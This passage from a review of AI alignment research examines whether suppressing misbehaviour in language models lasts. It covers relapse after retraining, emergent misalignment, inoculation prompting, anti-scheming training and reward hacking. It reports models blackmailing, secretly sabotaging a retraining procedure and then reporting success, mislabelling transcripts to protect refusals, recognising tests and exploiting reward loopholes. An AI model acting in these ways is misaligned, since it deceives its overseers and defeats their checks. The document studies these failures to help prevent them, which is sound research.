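Suppose the model writes four continuations of a half-finished piece of cheating. Three end in the planted answer and score −1, and one recovers and scores +1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so A is 1.73 for the recovery and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four had cheated, their scores would be identical and the model would have nothing to learn from them, so PEARL would discard the group. Comparing continuations only with others from the same start also keeps the easy cases, where the model writes from scratch, from outweighing the difficult ones.

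### Retraining on the original bad data

To test whether the suppression lasted, He and colleagues trained the suppressed models on the data that had caused the misbehaviour. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B after increasing amounts of insecure code. The 18,000 examples are the original 6,000 repeated three times. The first row shows the original model, which had never learned the behaviour.

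| Model | Before insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Recovery examples | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| Training on secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 16.84% |
| GRPO after supervised fine-tuning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL after supervised fine-tuning | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

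Supervised fine-tuning looked successful at first, but misalignment then almost quadrupled, whereas it stayed below 2% with PEARL. PEARL also did better on 48 questions not used in training, ending at 2.0% misalignment compared with 10.4% for supervised fine-tuning. PEARL's reward came from the same model that graded the main test, so training might have overfitted to that grader, but PEARL also did much better when scored by three other graders.

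Training on insecure code made the original model (first row) worse than any of the suppressed models in the table, so the rebound does not show that the old behaviour had survived suppression. The insecure code may have taught the suppressed models much of that behaviour anew, even though safety training had made them harder to corrupt. Beigi and colleagues' coding model, by contrast, relapsed faster than it had first learned to cheat. An original model given the same safety examples would be a better control, because it would separate the effect of those examples from any trace of the earlier misbehaviour.

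Practising on bad beginnings accounts for only part of PEARL's advantage. PEARL also generates up to three times as many answers per prompt as the GRPO version in the table, and GRPO did better without the initial supervised fine-tuning. When He and colleagues skipped that stage and gave both methods 24 answers per prompt, GRPO ended at 1.50% and PEARL at 0.12%. Practising on bad beginnings still helped, but reinforcement learning alone gave most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

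PEARL's effect on cheating was less durable. After training on 2,000 examples of the original bad data, the PEARL version of GPT-OSS-20B cheated on 21.8% of questions, up from 2.0%. The versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, recovery examples and GRPO all ended up cheating on 35% to 36%.

On Qwen3-4B, PEARL lost its lead over supervised fine-tuning. Both had cheating rates of about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, but the supervised model cheated much less after 2,000. He et al. suggest that supervised examples work well when they can address a specific cue directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because PEARL did better on GPT-OSS-20B with the same cues.

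The researchers also checked whether the cheating had moved from the final answer into the reasoning. In 33% of the cheating model's correct answers, the reasoning had still been leading towards the planted option. Every suppression method reduced this to 7% or less. The check covered only 30 questions, but they found no sign that training had hidden the behaviour in the reasoning.

### Relapse after ordinary training

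Retraining on bad data matters most for models that anyone can download, because an attacker can choose the data and keep training until the safeguards fail. A developer acting in good faith has no reason to train on a model's old misbehaviour, but does need to know whether routine training, such as training to improve the model's mathematics, will undo an earlier fix.

He and colleagues tested this with 6,000 reasoning examples, half mathematics and half code. The cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B roughly doubled under every method they tested, reaching 12.4% with GRPO and 4.1% with PEARL. In Qwen3-4B, it rose from 3.9% to 4.5% with supervised fine-tuning and from 1.6% to 4.0% with PEARL. Broad misalignment did not return, and in the supervised model it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. These effects are much smaller than those of the bad data, though a doubled cheating rate could still matter in a model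 that handles millions of tasks.

The evidence on unlearned knowledge is similar. Yang and colleagues also retrained their models on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. For six standard unlearning methods on two models, scores on the forgotten celebrity facts rose from zero to between 14% and 64%. The test included only questions that the model had got wrong, so any reshuffling of its guesses would raise the score towards 33%, and ten of the twelve results were no higher than that. The clear exception was Qwen 2.5 3B after gradient ascent, at 64%. For the invented authors, the overlap with correct answers rose only to between 20% and 27%, and randomly mismatched answers already overlapped by about 20%.

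Ordinary training is therefore usually a milder threat than deliberate retraining, but its effect depends on the data, and even harmless data can cause a relapse. Qi and colleagues saw harmful answers increase after training a chat model to summarise conversations, and the questions that restored forgotten authors' names were harmless too. A developer can catch many such relapses by repeating the original safety tests after every round of training. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can also screen the data for forbidden topics, but Yoon and colleagues point out that this would miss data that resembles the forgotten material only in its wording.

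## Misbehaviour outside the situations used in training

A different prompt is enough to reveal a coverage gap, whereas relapse requires someone to train the model again. Outsiders rarely know which prompt would reveal a gap. Researchers who train a model to misbehave do know, because they chose the training data, so they can test whether a remedy still works on prompts that resemble that data.

### Emergent misalignment and its cues

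The insecure-code model that He and colleagues tried to repair showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

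The same code had no such effect when the user in each training example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalises from the intent behind the answers as well as their content.

Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for responses as Python strings, even in models that had seemed unaffected. This suggests that the bad data shifts the model's behaviour in general and also teaches it to behave especially badly when a prompt looks like the training data. A remedy could remove the general shift but leave the response to these cues in place. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Conditional misalignment*. The term refers to a coverage gap in which a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains cues resembling earlier training data.

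Researchers tried two simple remedies on GPT-4o: mixing ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code training data, or training on such conversations afterwards. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer inside a code template that contained nothing harmful.

| Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code template |
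|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

On the plain questions, a model trained on 90% insecure code was almost indistinguishable from the original GPT-4o. Mixing the training data had hidden most of the problem, which reappeared under the template. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with a misbehaviour rate of 31.2% under the template when a fifth of its data was insecure code.

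Training on helpful data afterwards worked far better. Each rate comes from about 2,400 answers (three models, eight questions and 100 answers to each), so 0.41% is roughly ten misaligned answers. That is more than the original model gave, but about fifty times lower than the rate for the 20% mixture, even though insecure code made up more than a third of this model's training examples. The helpful examples were ordinary chat and did not directly correct the model's behaviour in code templates, but the suppression mostly spread there too.

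A topic can also be a cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A tester who had not seen the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

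### Inoculation prompting

A third remedy leaves the bad answers in the training data but adds an instruction to produce them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. After training, without that instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

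The likely reason is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Supervised fine-tuning pushes less on tokens the model already expects, such as the words that follow "I cannot" in a refusal. If the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question, the push is 0.99. With an instruction to speak Spanish, the probability might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05. The model still doesn't expect the capitals, so it learns to use them.

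The same method reduces emergent misalignment. When the training data included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code and on two other narrow datasets gave far fewer misaligned answers after the instruction was removed. They still wrote insecure code, because the instruction targeted only the broader effect. The instruction's meaning also mattered, since a very similar one that did not mention flaws in the code failed to prevent misalignment.

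But the instruction can itself become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 examples whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 examples all asked for the answer in an unusual format, and when a question used that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler 1% of the time or less, but restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often brought back the Hitler persona.

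A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better in the same experiment, suppressing the persona in every model. Only instructions very close to the original wording revived it. The side effect is real, but its size depends heavily on details that a developer may not be able to predict.

This misbehaviour also depends on who wrote the training answers. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, whereas these examples came from elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues approximated the difference by training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by itself or by another model. Under the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Instructions with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training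 on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

Three newer methods are meant to keep the benefit without the cues. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address a weakness of the original method, which includes no examples of the model behaving well without being asked to behave badly. They set aside 5% of the data as clean examples and paired them with many different ordinary instructions. They repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. Across six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, this reduced unrequested bad behaviour more than plain inoculation did, and preserved more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied instructions contributed to the improvement.

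The method depends on choosing the clean examples carefully. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put bad examples among the clean ones, the models misbehaved much more outside the situations used in training. Inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm. The models still misbehaved when someone explicitly asked them to.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a detachable set of weights that already produces the bad behaviour. They attach these weights during fine-tuning and remove them before use. The method involves no particular wording, and its simplest version left far fewer and weaker cues than an inoculation prompt. It also worked for hate speech, which a safety-trained model refuses to write however it is instructed. But the simplest version preserved less of the wanted behaviour, and a version that preserved more also left more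 cues.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried using a cue that nobody would type by accident. Before fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, they trained it on documents in which AIs behave badly only in a mode marked by an invented word. This cut misaligned answers from 41% to 17% on tests unlike the fine-tuning data. But some of the misbehaviour returned when prompts resembled the training instructions, even without the invented word. Overall, the method did no better than ordinary inoculation prompting.

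Inoculation may still be worthwhile for a developer who controls the model's inputs, since misbehaviour under a few unusual instructions is better than misbehaviour everywhere. It is less suitable for a model that anyone can download and instruct freely.

### From chat to agentic tasks

Coverage gaps can appear without a deliberately planted cue. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had become broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where a model carries out a task with tools. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

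MacDiarmid and colleagues also used inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning, which reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude. The models in MacDiarmid's study generated their own training answers and reasoned before answering, which may explain why the method worked so well there. Dubiński and colleagues found that training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with written reasoning cut its misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of the drop remained when they deleted the reasoning from the training answers, so the reasoning itself probably caused only part of it.

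Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic results with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report that most of their models learned to cheat on coding tasks, but that broad misalignment followed only some of the time. Results differed greatly between tests. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of a test designed to tempt it, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of standard open-ended questions. Inoculation did not clearly help. On the two tests that revealed the most misalignment, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates. This comparison used only one model, so it does not refute the Anthropic result, but other developers cannot count on the 75–90% figure.

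The Claude 4 models that sometimes chose blackmail had a similar gap between chat and agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Pretraining data includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

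Adding descriptions of software tools to chat-based safety training, along with longer and more varied instructions, narrowed the gap. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful for answering them, but the model improved faster on agentic tests than with the plain chat data. The gain was modest, but it suggests that part of the gap came from how the prompts looked rather than what the model had to decide.

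### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

A developer cannot write a training example for every situation, so it is useful to know which examples generalise most widely. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training examples on three agentic tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of data | Average misbehaviour |
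|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the training examples for both the second and third rows, the model always behaved well and the dilemmas closely resembled the tests. Training removed less than a third of the misbehaviour when the examples showed only good behaviour (second row), and most of it when they also explained the values behind that behaviour (third row). The explanations appeared in the answer itself, not in a separate chain of thought.

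The advice data differed much more from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools to misuse. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, misbehaviour was 19%, close to its starting rate. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from improving the answers, rather than from the conversations about ethical dilemmas themselves.

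Training on the advice data also gave better results in the broader audits, and Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison adds only weak support to the experiments.

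In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the data contained no conversations and the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a mild test of durability. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

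Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more clearly that the reasons given for a behaviour affect how far the effects of training spread. They gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B different documents explaining the same taste in cheese. One set attributed it to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

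They used the same approach on a test in which the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. They first trained models on documents explaining how an AI should think about its own replacement, then fine-tuned them on single chat exchanges without tools. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. When the models were instead fine-tuned without the documents, on answers that included reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14% respectively. So chat data can produce good behaviour in agentic tasks if the model has already learned what the examples are meant to teach.

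More fine-tuning data can sometimes make up for missing documents. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour came close to zero without the documents. With the documents, the model needed about a tenth as much fine-tuning data, which was their main advantage in this case.

Li and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-32B, after training on a bare list of rules, reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%. Such reinterpretation resembles substitution on a small scale, since a model that is not allowed to break a rule openly can use it to reach the same end.

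### Training models not to act covertly

The strongest evidence that suppression can spread comes from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The study examined *covert actions*, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers wrote a short set of rules against deception and trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult the rules before acting. The training covered only one kind of covert action, secretly breaking rules.

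Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the average rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell after training from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The evaluations covered much more than the training tasks did, including sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. Different researchers had built them separately from the training tasks, so this was a thorough held-out test. If training against one kind of deception simply pushed models towards another, the rates on some evaluations should have risen enough to show in the average.

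The result was weaker on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code without doing so. Deception fell by just over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently in the two settings, so the reductions are not directly comparable.

One possible explanation is that the models had become better at recognising tests. The share of cases in which o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5% after the training, and o4-mini's share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts.

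These stated thoughts can explain only part of the improvement. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in every one of the 4.5% of cases where it mentioned a test, and noticing the test always stopped it, that would account for only 4.5 points of a 12.6-point drop, so most of o3's improvement must have another cause. For o4-mini, the same extreme assumption accounts for at most 5.5 of 8.4 points. The true contributions are probably much smaller.

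That cause could still be awareness that the model does not put into words. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, cite an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never chose blackmail in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the rate rose to about 7%, so the model's earlier behaviour was partly a response to the test. Written reasoning may also become less informative about such awareness. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

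Safety training can make models more aware of tests, but so can training for capabilities. Stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6% over an experimental round of reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and contained no safety training. A developer who gave up training against deception would still have to deal with models that recognise tests.

Most of the gain also survived further training. Apollo Research describes an o4-mini model that went through more capabilities training, such as coding, after its training against covert actions. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, so the model kept about 94% of the improvement. Its reasoning changed somewhat, and it began to treat the rules a little more like suggestions. The test covered ordinary later training, not deliberate attempts to bring deception back.

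In a harder test, the researchers first gave o4-mini a hidden goal, to sabotage its successor. The model then acted covertly even in situations that had nothing to do with the goal. Training against covert actions largely suppressed the goal, but testers looking for failures still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. The researchers did not make the model resist this training, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a model that understood the training and tried to keep its goal.

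### New failures found in summer 2026

A year after the original blackmail experiments, Lynch and colleagues looked for other serious failures in models from six developers. They invented situations in which a failure would do harm, used an automated auditor to simulate them, and read the transcripts. In these simulations, some models sabotaged research, helped cover up fraud, gave false labels to other models' behaviour and coached an employee to leak confidential information.

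In the sabotage scenario, an AI company planned to remove a model's ability to say it withdrew consent, and overruled the research agent's objections. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the procedure would do nothing, then reported success. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many of them blocked the work and told the team.

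Gemini interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that the situation might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. Recognising a test made o3 less likely to act covertly, but it had no obvious effect of that kind on Gemini. There were too few runs to conclude more.

The experiment that produced the false labels was better controlled. Models read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether that model had complied, so the correct answer was always no. When the prompt stated that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the consequences were reversed, the rate was 3.3%. Only the stated use of the label had changed, so it must have caused most of the errors.

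A stricter definition of compliance reduced Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then usually gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose. Lynch and colleagues consider open refusal acceptable because the people running the system can see it, whereas a false label misleads them.

The study by Lynch and colleagues was not designed to test whether these cases are the blackmail problem reappearing in other forms. It compared finished models, with no before-and-after test and no control, so its results cannot distinguish behaviour that replaced blackmail from problems that were already there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails badly in 2% of the situations testers can think of. If they try 200 situations, they will find about four failures, even if nobody had trained the model against blackmail.

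The failures also had different purposes. In the original scenario, blackmail protected the model from shutdown. A model that helps a founder hide a payment to himself is serving the user, and in the fraud scenario models from several developers altered company records in most runs. That looks like ordinary compliance with a harmful request that the model failed to recognise or refuse. The false labels are more plausibly a side effect of safety training, because the models seemed to be protecting refusals they considered right. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the much lower error rates of other developers' models don't show that Claude's training caused the errors.

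The rates are imprecise because each model had only 20 runs, and a count of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted each scenario while testing it on particular models, which makes those models more likely to fail and the others look better by comparison. Still, the cases show that models with good results on the old blackmail test can fail in other situations, as expected if there is a coverage gap.

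A better test for substitution would measure many behaviours each time developers suppress one. The setting in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) would suit this test. Claude worked on ten categories of failure, one at a time, and for each found training that improved results on the relevant benchmarks without reducing the model's capabilities. Running the benchmarks for all ten categories after each fix, and on a control, would show whether reducing one failure made any of the others more common.

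## New exploits when the reward still pays for them

Substitution is most likely during reinforcement learning, because training can keep rewarding what a behaviour achieves after developers start to penalise the behaviour itself. For example, Beigi and colleagues' coding model had three ways of cheating and relied on the third once the other two stopped working.

### Why the next-best exploit gains ground

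Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding model can respond to a task in three ways. Honest work earns a reward of 1, exploit A earns 3 and exploit B earns 2. After some training, the model uses A on 80% of tasks, and honest work and B on 10% each. The developers then notice A and subtract 4 from its reward, so it earns −1.

Methods such as GRPO reinforce answers that score above their group's average, which is now 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.5. Honest work scores 1.5 above this average and exploit B scores 2.5 above it, so training makes both more likely, but B's probability rises faster.

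In a simplified model of how this continues, each round multiplies each option's share by 2^r, where r is its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, A's share halves, B's quadruples and the share of honest work doubles.

| Round after the penalty | Exploit A | Exploit B | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 9% | 73% | 18% |
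| 3 | 1% | 88% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 94% | 6% |

Honest work doubles in the first round, so a developer who stopped there would think the penalty was working. But as A disappears, the average reward rises above 1 and training starts to discourage honest work. By round 4, the model cheats on 94% of tasks, more than before the penalty. A larger penalty on A would only make A disappear faster. Honest work becomes dominant in the long run only if it also earns a higher reward than B.

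Training can reinforce B only if the model sometimes tries it. If the model uses B in one answer out of 1,000 and writes a group of 16 answers per prompt, B appears in about 1.6% of groups. A short test could easily miss it, but a training run with 10,000 groups would reinforce it in about 160 of them. Chance therefore affects when, and sometimes whether, a model discovers an exploit.

### Displaced exploits in real training runs

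Many coding tasks used in training ask a model to repair a bug that someone has already fixed in a public project, so the model can earn the reward by finding the published fix instead of working one out. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe this problem in training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents. They removed the later fixes from the projects' version histories. In one audit after this change, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

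Such a large difference creates strong training pressure towards downloading. Zarov and colleagues concluded that closing one route often moved the cheating to another. However, they do not report how often agents downloaded fixes before the histories changed, so the audit cannot show how much of the downloading was new.

Other developers describe similar sequences. In preliminary experiments for *AuraForge* (2026), researchers hid the parts of a project's history that contained the solution, but agents kept exploiting the rest, so they removed the whole history. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes many new forms of reward hacking in later stages of training, including attempts to reconnect a project to GitHub. The developers blocked commands that contained both a repository link and a network tool. When they read through the model's attempts afterward, they found that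 the cheating had effectively stopped.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team measured which shortcuts still helped their model succeed after they cleaned up its training environments. The model searched a project's history in 21.1% of attempts, but these succeeded slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%). Retrieving a finished solution was rare at first, like exploit B. The model did this in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those succeeded.

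The team then added a monitor that penalised known shortcuts, and used an AI reviewer to look for new ones to add to the monitor's list. With the monitor, the share of tasks on three benchmarks that the model solved using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it solved without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. But the same monitor was used for both the penalties and the measurements, so a solution that used a shortcut it missed would count as honest.

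### Patching loopholes for 100 rounds

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when patching continues throughout training. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments in which a model earns points by planning within written rules, without being told to look for loopholes. Thirty-two of the environments reconstruct real rules, such as those on drug patents, as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed.

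Each round of training had five steps:

1. The model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, read the rules, the scoring system and all patches so far, then wrote six plans.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned each plan into a set of actions and calculated its score, using a description of the environment that the first model could not see.
3. A plan that broke a patch earned no reward. Any other plan earned up to 1 for its rank within the group, plus 1 if it beat the best score so far or 0.5 if it did not.
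4. Training reinforced the plans that earned more than the group's average.
5. Gemini wrote a patch against each successful exploit and added it to the list for the next round.

After ten rounds in each of the reconstructed environments, the model had found 61% of the loopholes that people had closed in reality. It found 43% when it read the growing list of patches but received no training, so training helped considerably. In the environments set in fictional worlds, however, the model found 52% of the planted loopholes with training and 61% when it wrote 60 plans without any training or patches.

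Liu and colleagues then extended training to 100 rounds in five of the reconstructed environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
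| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes kept appearing throughout training, but their scores did not keep rising. The best scores came in the first half of training in nearly every environment, and almost immediately in two of them. Many later plans reused the mechanism of an earlier exploit, reworded to comply with the patches, and scored poorly. In four of the five environments, no plan passed in the last round. This could be chance, since each round had only six plans, or the patches may have eventually made exploits, or valid plans of any kind, much harder to write.

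Larger penalties did not solve the problem either. In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied every negative item in the scoring system by up to 20. In a social media environment, for instance, this would raise the penalty for a suspended account from 100 points to 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes even when penalties were 20 times their original size. This is likely because the penalties applied to bad outcomes rather than to exploits, so a plan that avoided suspension would also avoid the penalty for it, whatever its size.

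These results illustrate how substitution can work but do not measure how easily AI could defeat real institutions. The rules were simulated, and nobody carried out the plans. Gemini also judged whether a plan exploited the same loophole that a real patch had closed, and it agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. None of the comparison methods used reinforcement learning without patches, so it is unclear how many of the later loopholes the model would have found anyway.

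The scoring system also stayed in place throughout the experiment, so the points that had made the patched plans attractive were still available. The results are therefore evidence about blocking exploits one at a time, but not much about what would happen if the designers fixed the reward.

### Penalties that cover every exploit

Penalties worked much better in a simpler setting. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returned one file with the puzzle and its answer and another with the test, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. The training reward depended only on passing, but the researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle.

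The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles. They then tried several remedies on this model. Cutting the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 brought the cheating rate below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best, keeping cheating near zero while the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

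Telling the model not to cheat also reduced cheating, but the share of puzzles it solved fell to zero with a strict instruction and settled near 40% with a milder one. Instructions may also fail to prevent cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prohibitions only delayed and reduced it in four models.

The penalties in *Countdown-Code* probably worked because they left no exploit B. Any successful tampering lowered the reward, whether the model had changed the test or the puzzle, and a comparison of the files was enough to detect it. But cheating still paid more than failing. If a model can solve a fraction s of a certain kind of puzzle, honest work earns s on average, while successful cheating earns 1 − p, where p is the penalty. Honest work therefore pays better only when

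s > 1 − p

With a penalty of 0.25, the model must solve more than 75% of such puzzles for honesty to earn more reward than cheating. A penalty of 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better, and suggests that the remaining cheating would be concentrated on puzzles the model could rarely solve.

The penalties also reduced a form of cheating they did not target. On ordinary programming problems, models sometimes hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, penalties during the puzzle training reduced the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another. Substitution would have raised these rates. However, the model earned no rewards on these problems during training, so it had no new incentive to cheat on them.

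A benchmark of training interventions on the smaller Qwen3-4B found similar benefits, but also large differences between runs. The model could pass programming problems by replacing the function that checked its code. It almost never did so at first, but cheated on about 79% of test problems after ordinary reinforcement learning. Penalising every cheating answer reduced this rate to about zero without making the model worse at programming. Leaving those answers out of training reduced it to 0.9%, while inoculation prompting gave inconsistent results.

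When the detector was right only 90% of the time, the penalty left an average cheating rate of 15%, but only one of the three runs had learned to cheat. In that run, undetected cheating earned enough to raise the average reward for cheating above the overall average, so training favoured cheating even though it penalised most cases.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports the same kind of variation between random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. Without a penalty, seven of ten runs ended in reward hacking. With the penalty, one run passed the visible tests on 55% of problems and all the tests on 38%, and the researchers classed it as honest. Another passed the visible tests on 92% but all the tests on only 7%. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a penalty works.

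Khalifa and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that penalising what a monitor can see sometimes teaches models to hide their misconduct.

### Finding exploits before training does

Developers can also search for exploits before a model has learned to use them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi did this in the coding environments used to train two large models. The developers removed leftover files that could reveal solutions, deleted later versions from project histories and cut off network access. They then used an AI agent to look for remaining exploits, starting with examples from earlier training.

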